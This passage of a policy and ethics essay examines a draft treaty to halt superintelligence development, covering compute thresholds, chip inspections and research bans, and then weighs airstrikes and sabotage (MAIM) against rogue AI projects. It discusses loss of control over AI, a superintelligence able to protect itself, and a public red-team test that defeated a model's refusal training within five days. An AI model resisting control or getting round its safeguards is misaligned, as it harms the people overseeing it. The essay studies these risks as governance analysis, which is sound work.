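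The rules would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

The middle band would also restrict developers outside the frontier companies. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized language model, for example, would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. Officials could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the upper limit.

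### Finding and watching the chips

Within 120 days, each member country would have to find every group of AI chips on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is practical because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

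Inspectors then check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. They can install cameras, measure electricity use, or repeat some of the work an operator has declared and compare the results. They can also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

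The agreement's moral drawback is surveillance, though most people would barely notice it because they own nothing the rules cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches over 700 nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras. But data centres, unlike uranium stores, may hold medical records and private messages. The draft bars inspectors from taking data away from a training site, and electricity readings reveal little about anyone's messages.

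Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology on earth. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it doesn't justify surveillance the treaty doesn't need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away. Once such chips work, resident inspectors will no longer be necessary and should leave.

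When the agreement was drafted in 2025, existing models did not obviously help much with AI research, so controlling training was enough. The draft warned that once models could automate much of that research, governments would also have to control how people use AI, which would be more invasive. By November 2026, METR had concluded that AI's help was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress had sped up. Inspectors would now need some idea of what people ask models to do, which would mean surveillance of ordinary users as well.

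### Limits on research and publication

Like the computing threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, the treaty's limits would weaken as training methods improve. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in four years 16 unregistered H100s could take nine days to train a model as capable as one that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

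The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Officials would class each kind of restricted work as monitored or prohibited, and members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they work. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 AI researchers.

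A ban on teaching and publishing restricts ideas, so it needs a stronger defence than a ban on large training runs. The draft calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defends this one as unavoidable. If its claim about falling costs is right, the ban is necessary, since the alternative would eventually be to monitor home computers. Whether the ban is proportionate depends on how narrowly officials define what it covers. The head of the treaty's technical body could change that definition immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the approval of the governments in charge. At the least, no researcher should go to prison for work that was legal when they began it.

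The precedents for government control of technical information are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether that law is constitutional. The United States also treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. Encryption now protects online payments, so this precedent shows that a cautious government may hold back useful technology.

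The ban is supposed to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, but it could delay that by blocking safety research that also makes models more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots better behaved and far more useful. Officials applying the draft agreement might have prohibited that work as an advance in capability.

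### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. They could admit others. Both would have to agree to every new decision, and either could veto what the technical body does. Only they could amend the treaty. Other members could suggest amendments but would be bound by whatever the two agreed. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions fast.

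A small country's signature on this treaty would be weak evidence that it thinks the terms are fair. Members would have consented in the sense that a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. But a state that stays out loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions, and the draft permits force against a state that builds towards superintelligence anyway.

Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane also ask whether the institution avoids serious injustice, whether it brings benefits that no feasible alternative would, and whether it keeps to its own rules and purposes.

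The draft could pass the test of benefits if the danger is as great as its authors believe. Its inspection rules are harder to defend. Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, but the inspection goes ahead only if the whole council agrees. The United States and China could therefore each block a search of their own territory, which Brazil could not do. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, but every other country would have to rely on the two most likely violators to police each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would remove the draft's worst inequality.

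A better defence of binding states that had no part in the drafting is that no country has a right to endanger everyone else. The duty not to build an uncontrollable superintelligence therefore does not depend on consent, just as a ban on drunk driving applies to drivers who never agreed to it. This argument supports the basic duty, but does not settle whether the limit should be 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or which research to forbid. Reasonable governments will disagree about these details, and those that have to obey should have a say. The treaty could let the council act at once and let a wider assembly overturn its decisions within a few months, which would give these governments a say without delaying action.

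### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for an unequal treaty against a dangerous technology is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members could share in peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations.

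The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and North Korea left. Its promise of disarmament has been less successful. The five nuclear states in the treaty still have their weapons, and New START, which limited the American and Russian arsenals, has expired, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The treaty was originally meant to last 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the others to disarm.

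The AI draft is fairer in one important way. It bans superintelligence for everyone, and the two countries in charge give up the most because they are closest to building it. But it has its own version of the 1967 cut-off. Between 50 and 100 models, most of them American or Chinese, had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using and selling them. A country without such a model could not train one while the treaty lasted. For decades, its hospitals and schools might depend on foreign companies that faced no new competitors.

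No state has a superintelligence to dismantle, so the equivalent of nuclear disarmament would be for the United States and China to give up their privileges under the treaty. They could promise council seats to other regions by a fixed date. They could also accept the same inspections as everyone else, including at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where the draft allows lighter checks. Unlike the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, these commitments should have deadlines and a penalty for missing them. For example, the treaty could lapse if the new members had not taken their seats by the agreed date.

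The equivalent of access to peaceful technology would be a right to use existing AI at a fair price. The draft's preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, and members could normally buy chips from one another, but no article obliges anyone to supply chips to a country that can't afford them. Council members would pay the coalition's regular budget, which would spare poor countries that cost.

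Poorer countries have begun to make their own demands. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". A treaty could require the United States and China to help fund the chip pools. It could not fully grant Mottley's request, because it would prevent every country from training a powerful new model on its own terms. Poorer countries would also forgo any growth and medicine that better AI might have brought them, so they have a strong claim to a guaranteed share of the benefits if the halt ever ends and superintelligence is built.

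### When the agreement should end

The draft treaty would have no end date, though its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the new systems.

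Setting the conditions for lifting the restrictions is a moral question because only the danger justifies them. Whoever sets the conditions decides how much risk everyone else bears from lifting the restrictions too late or too soon. Governments that keep them after the danger has passed deny patients a cure and researchers their freedom for no good reason, while governments that lift them too soon expose everyone to the catastrophe the treaty was supposed to prevent.

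Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a limit on AI training. Finke examined eight cases, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified when it would have served its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke considers an agreement in which NATO's members and China limit training and raise the limit in steps. They would first have to agree on what the limit is meant to prevent, which might be loss of control over AI, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence, or mass unemployment. A government that fears only loss of control could be ready to lift the limit years before one that also fears mass unemployment.

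Finke grades seven possible rules for relaxing the limit. The most important grade is for accuracy, meaning how well a rule tracks the real risk. The other columns show how easily signatories could verify that its condition has been met, how much freedom the rule leaves them, and how well similar rules have worked before.

| Rule for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
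|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be decided later | – | – | High | Medium |

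If the limit ends on a fixed date, companies can prepare for that date and race as soon as it arrives, whether or not AI has become safer. If it ends after a period without incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limit can cause one. A few quiet years under restrictions are also weak evidence of what would happen without them. If the limit can end only once a particular country joins a global project, that country can keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

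Progress in safety has the best grade for accuracy, but safety tests can be misleading. Finke describes a system that developers had trained to resist requests for harmful content. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. If a treaty's limits had been lifted because of the first result, they would have been lifted too early.

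Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

This arrangement lets the least cautious signatory end the limit by refusing to extend it. The draft treaty instead requires both the United States and China to agree to any permanent increase in the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely, perhaps because its rival stood to gain more from new AI.

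A rough calculation suggests that, at first, ending the limit too early is a worse mistake than extending it too long. Suppose that ending it while AI is still dangerous would carry a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that two more years of research would remove this risk. About 1.6 per cent of the world's people die in two years. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, extending the limit leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance that AI is still dangerous is more than about one in six. This favours extending the limit automatically unless most members vote against it.

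Each such extension might look reasonable when governments make it, but after ten of them about 15 per cent of the people alive at the start would have died. After the first few extensions, therefore, the limit should lapse unless those who want to keep it win a vote. Countries outside the council should vote too, because their people are also waiting.

The rules for leaving need a similar balance. Finke proposes four months' notice because the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time, and signatories would need to be able to respond if an outsider began one. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice and also requires the departing state to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. This makes it much harder for a state to join, build up its chips and then leave to race, but a government also has to be very sure of the treaty before signing because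 it would be hard to leave.

### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for their agreement. The presidents of the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries then give each other yearly confidential reports on their most important systems and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and try out inspections. The full treaty takes effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

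In 2026, diplomacy began with other countries instead. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The leaders wanted compulsory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were absent.

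The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to the General Assembly, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement at once.

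On 9 November, the Paris Call was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. But it requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence weakens even these mild promises, since the companies that signed still have to compete with Google and Meta.

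At the summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also need common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A year is fast for a treaty, but the deadline may still be too late because it falls after the six to twelve months that Amodei gave in his September warning about AI agents.

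None of these initiatives includes a call for a halt, but they let countries without a seat on the draft treaty's council work out what they want in return for accepting limits before the two leading powers write the terms. They can't replace an agreement between those powers, which is still possible. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The first stage, a joint declaration on AI, would need no inspectors or new technology, so if it never happens, it will be because at least one of the two governments did not want it.

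## Force against states that keep building: airstrikes and sabotage

A treaty does not stop a government that refuses to sign it, or one that signs and cheats. Sanctions may also fail if that government expects superintelligence to make it the world's strongest power. Some people therefore think other states should be ready to use force, and some think the threat of force could restrain AI development without any treaty.

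### Two proposals and a draft article

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in a March 2023 essay for *TIME*. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He argued that nuclear-armed members should even accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

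Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an agreement, not asking any government to start bombing at once. But his rule covers countries that never accepted the agreement, including nuclear-armed ones. He expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, and someone who agrees will accept far greater dangers to prevent that than someone who puts the risk at one in twenty.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would write a similar rule into law. Any member could take "Protective Actions", including military attack, if it had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence or about to start. The target could be a country that had never joined or had left. Force would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. The attacker could not annex territory or use the threat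 as a pretext for regime change. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell theirs out because they think clear rules deter better and are harder to abuse. But a single member decides whether to attack, and the treaty's Executive Council, where the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, reviews the decision only afterwards. Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. When it became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution, and each kept a right to act alone if they could not act together. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still there.

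*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases deterrence on rivalry between states rather than agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. In their view, rivals would therefore sabotage any such project before it was finished, and no state will attempt one if all of them know this. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the retaliation.

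MAIM includes an escalation ladder, a series of steps from covert interference to open attack that gives the other side several chances to back down. Delaney, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that rivals will behave this way by default. The recommendation is to make the stand-off safer by discussing limits in advance, opening projects to inspection and not fortifying data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

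Under Yudkowsky's moratorium and the draft treaty, the states that use force have stopped building superintelligence themselves. By MAIM's logic, however, a state could sabotage a rival's project while continuing its own. Delaney expects this sabotage to provoke escalation, and thinks a country frightened enough to attack would probably agree to limits on its own work too.

### What just war theory and the UN Charter allow

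Under just war theory, a state needs more than a good aim to justify going to war. It needs a just cause, normally defence against aggression, and the authority to fight. Force has to be a last resort with a reasonable prospect of success, and the harm has to be proportionate to the good. On the traditional view, a war that fails any one of these conditions is unjust.

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two exceptions. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, can both veto the Council's decisions, so it will not authorise a strike on either of them. MAIM has an additional legal problem because it consists of threats.

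The draft treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a treaty cannot override the Charter or take away the rights of countries that never joined the treaty.

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish pre-empting an attack that is about to happen from preventing a danger that may arise later. The classic test of pre-emption comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels in 1837 when a British force crossed the border and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Prevention fails this test, and it should, because a state that faces a distant danger has time to try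 other things and the danger may never arrive. Letting governments attack rivals for what they might do in ten years would also put almost every country at risk of attack.

The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a looser standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A superintelligence project could meet the last two conditions, but it would usually fail the first, because a company that hopes to cure cancer and make money does not intend to injure anyone. Police do stop drunk drivers who mean no harm, which is a good reason to think that somebody may stop reckless builders too. But the comparison does not justify airstrikes, because police do not stop drunk drivers with force that endangers everyone nearby.

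Imminence matters because when an attack is about to happen, the defender can usually be fairly sure of it and has no other way to stop it. With AI, these two conditions may not hold at the same time. Because a finished superintelligence might be able to protect itself, outsiders' last chance to stop a project may come months before anybody can be sure that it is dangerous. Supporters of force argue that the chance to act is running out, while opponents argue that the danger is unproven. Striking first is normally justified only when both conditions are met.

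Even a state with a just cause must follow the laws of war, which protect civilians and civilian property and forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commercial data centre employs civilians and may run services for hospitals. Under the draft treaty, attackers need only limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is weaker than existing law, and the drafters have no good reason to weaken it.

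### Whether the strikes on Iraq and Iran worked

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the preventive strike on Osirak, which people often cite as a success, had mixed effects. Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack, and the attack led it to start a secret one. That programme was badly run and had to take a slower technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Defenders of the strike answer that, without it, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody can rule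 that out. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Scher and colleagues list the attacks on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to what they call America's "ongoing" pre-emption of Iran's nuclear work, though by Webster's standard it was prevention. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States hit three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and its missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

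The strikes damaged Iran's equipment. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the resulting delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which left other countries knowing less about what it was doing. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

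A negotiated limit had done better in that respect. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Critics considered it a fatal flaw that the agreement's restrictions were temporary, but the effects of bombing are temporary too. This makes it hard to call the 2025 attacks a last resort, at least for the United States, which had abandoned the agreement.

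AI projects would probably recover faster than nuclear ones. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a model and carry on. It adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never halted development.

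Attacks on equipment also leave research untouched. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM would not stop improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country that lost two-thirds of its chips could train the same model a year later on the chips it had left. A year's delay may be worthwhile if governments use it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but they would have to do so just after one of them had bombed another.

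### Self-defence or coercion

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research institute RAND as calling threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are only trying to keep a balance of power.

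Whether this is self-defence depends on what the rivals would lose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or completely block a nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a plan in advance, and the defender could use decoys and other precautions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would lose influence and wealth but could still deter an invasion. Losing influence is not a just cause for war. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, would be in much greater danger of domination. They therefore have the best claim to self-defence on these grounds, but they are also the least able to sabotage an American or Chinese project, which MAIM requires.

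Some of MAIM's stated aims go beyond defence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presents MAIM to Americans, lists maintaining "strategic advantage" among its purposes. A country may work harder to stay ahead, but it has no right to bomb a competitor for catching up.

Loss of control is a better justification, because nuclear weapons would not protect anyone from an AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja also make this argument, and note that even a country's allies would have reason for grave concern. But the argument also applies to the attacker's own project. A government that builds superintelligence while calling it too dangerous for its rival to build is claiming that it alone can control the technology. The government can claim self-defence with some consistency only if it has stopped building, or has offered to stop if its rival does.

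Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends, so it is better that they agree on some rules. This is a fair defence of the rules, but it doesn't justify the attacks, because predicting that states will do something does not make it permissible. Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage. The norm against attacking other countries has lasted through many violations, and weakening it during the transition to safer governance would do harm that outlasted the dispute over AI.

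Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM a state protects itself by striking first. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons.

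Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, and make their infrastructure harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, which they think would deter conflict without slowing American progress.

These alternatives use less force, so by the test of necessity governments should prefer them if they work. They address the fear of domination but do much less about loss of control, because a promise not to attack protects reckless projects as much as careful ones. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, with no single decisive moment. If that is wrong, stronger defences could leave the world with fewer ways to stop a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once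 AI projects could resist sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. Anyone who recommends resilience therefore has to be fairly sure that nobody will ever need to stop a project from outside.

### Red lines that nobody can see

MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work. The red line that would trigger an attack has to come before the danger, everyone has to know where it is, and others have to be able to tell when somebody crosses it. The state that makes the threat has to be able and willing to carry it out. The other government has to respond to costs and benefits, and the threatened loss has to outweigh what it would gain by crossing the line. MIRI thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, especially those about the red line.

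Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement, as the line. But AI takes over research gradually. Its help sped up Anthropic's progress during 2026, yet no day that year stands out as the one when China should have acted. A country can also cross the line in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. And a foreign intelligence agency is even less able than the developers to predict what their next model will be capable of.

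AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) agrees that states would find their rivals' AI progress harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

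Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. The United States has never announced exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Delaney adds that Russia does not know what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but would behave more aggressively if it were sure that no NATO country would do so.

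Vagueness is more acceptable in those cases because the forbidden acts are plainly hostile. An attack on a power grid is deliberate and has no peaceful purpose. But an AI laboratory could cross an unannounced line during routine work, such as an effort to improve medicine, and its government might learn of the line only when the attacks began. Defending countries can also misjudge what they see. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that no longer existed, although inspectors had worked in the country for years. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, true or not. A sincere mistake may partly excuse the leaders who attack, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the people they kill.

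MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or gathers many of them in one place. Outsiders can see a chip factory far more easily than an algorithm. An early line would improve deterrence but weaken the moral case for an attack, because a country with a new chip factory may be years from any dangerous system and may never build one. The easier a line is to monitor, the more clearly a strike for crossing it is preventive. Crossing an early line is therefore a much better reason for inspections or export controls than for airstrikes.

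Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM between the United States and China would slow AI by six months or more. Delaney reaches this figure by multiplying three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would in that case delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down.

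But the second estimate already includes the six-month delay, so the first two estimates alone give the delay a probability of 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves about 17 per cent for the outcome in which China's attack causes the delay but the United States does not back down. On these figures, an attack that causes the delay still has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

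### A proportionality sum

If a strike on a data centre lowered the risk of human extinction by five percentage points, it would save 410 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, in expectation. Suppose it also raised the risk of a nuclear war by two points, and that the war would kill five billion people. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill about that many, mostly through famine. The added risk of war would then cause 100 million expected deaths, leaving a net saving of 310 million lives. If the strike lowered the risk of extinction by only half a point, it would save 41 million lives, fewer than the 100 million lost. It would have to lower the risk by about 1.2 points for the expected lives saved to equal those lost.

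The five-point reduction assumes that the intelligence is right and the strike works, but the risk of war exists either way. The table below shows how the result, in millions of lives, changes as confidence in the intelligence and in the strike declines.

| Chance the intelligence is right | Chance the strike works | Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
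| 100% | 100% | 5 points | 410 | 100 | +310 |
| 80% | 60% | 2.4 points | 197 | 100 | +97 |
| 50% | 40% | 1 point | 82 | 100 | −18 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.5 points | 41 | 100 | −59 |

A government should therefore not attack if it has a 50 per cent chance of being right about the target and a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project. Those odds do not seem too pessimistic given what happened in Iraq, at Osirak and in Iran.

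On an impersonal view, the sum leaves out most of what matters, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as the deaths it involves would approve even the strike in the last row, because the 41 million would count as 123 million. But nuclear war could also damage humanity's long-term prospects, and a frightened, impoverished world might build superintelligence less carefully. The sum also leaves out the people who would have lived longer with the AI that the strike delays.

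The expected total also doesn't show who would die. Most victims of a nuclear famine would live in countries that had neither built the system nor bombed it. A rights theorist will say that a government may not gamble with their lives merely because the expected total favours it. Defenders of a strike can reply that the AI project also puts the same people's lives at risk. This is a serious argument for stopping the project by some means, but it supports bombing only if the attacker has already tried means that don't endanger them. A coalition strong enough to threaten airstrikes could usually cut off a small country's supply of chips first.

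A rule that permits force can also be applied more than once. If ten strikes each carry a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war is about 18 per cent. Other governments can apply the same rule using their own estimates, and a government that already fears its rival will tend to choose figures that favour an attack. If the target's government expects a strike, it may hide its project, hurry to finish it or attack first.

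A strike on a nuclear-armed state is therefore proportionate only if the danger is large, the evidence is strong and the attack is likely to stop the project for good. A strike on a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally is easier to justify as proportionate because the risk of escalation is much smaller. The most likely targets of such a policy are therefore weaker states, although the United States and China are much closer to building superintelligence.

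### Breaking international law to improve it

Nearly every strike discussed here would be illegal without the Security Council's approval. Allen Buchanan argued in *From Nuremberg to Kosovo* (2001) that states may sometimes break international law to reform it. There are few legal ways to change international law, and some improvements began as violations. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize and burn slave ships, over Brazil's protests. Brazil banned the slave trade within months, and the trade soon collapsed.

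Buchanan lists considerations that make an illegal act harder or easier to justify. It is harder to justify if the legal system comes close to the rule of law, is reasonably just, and is legitimate. It is also harder if the act violates one of the system's most basic and defensible principles. An illegal act is easier to justify if it is likely to bring a large improvement, especially by making the system more legitimate, more just or more faithful to its own best principles.

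Two considerations favour using force against an AI project. International law has weak legitimacy, since the Security Council veto protects the states most likely to endanger everyone, and a working rule against building uncontrollable superintelligence would be an enormous improvement. But the ban on attacking other states is one of international law's most basic and defensible principles, so the attacker needs an exceptionally good justification.

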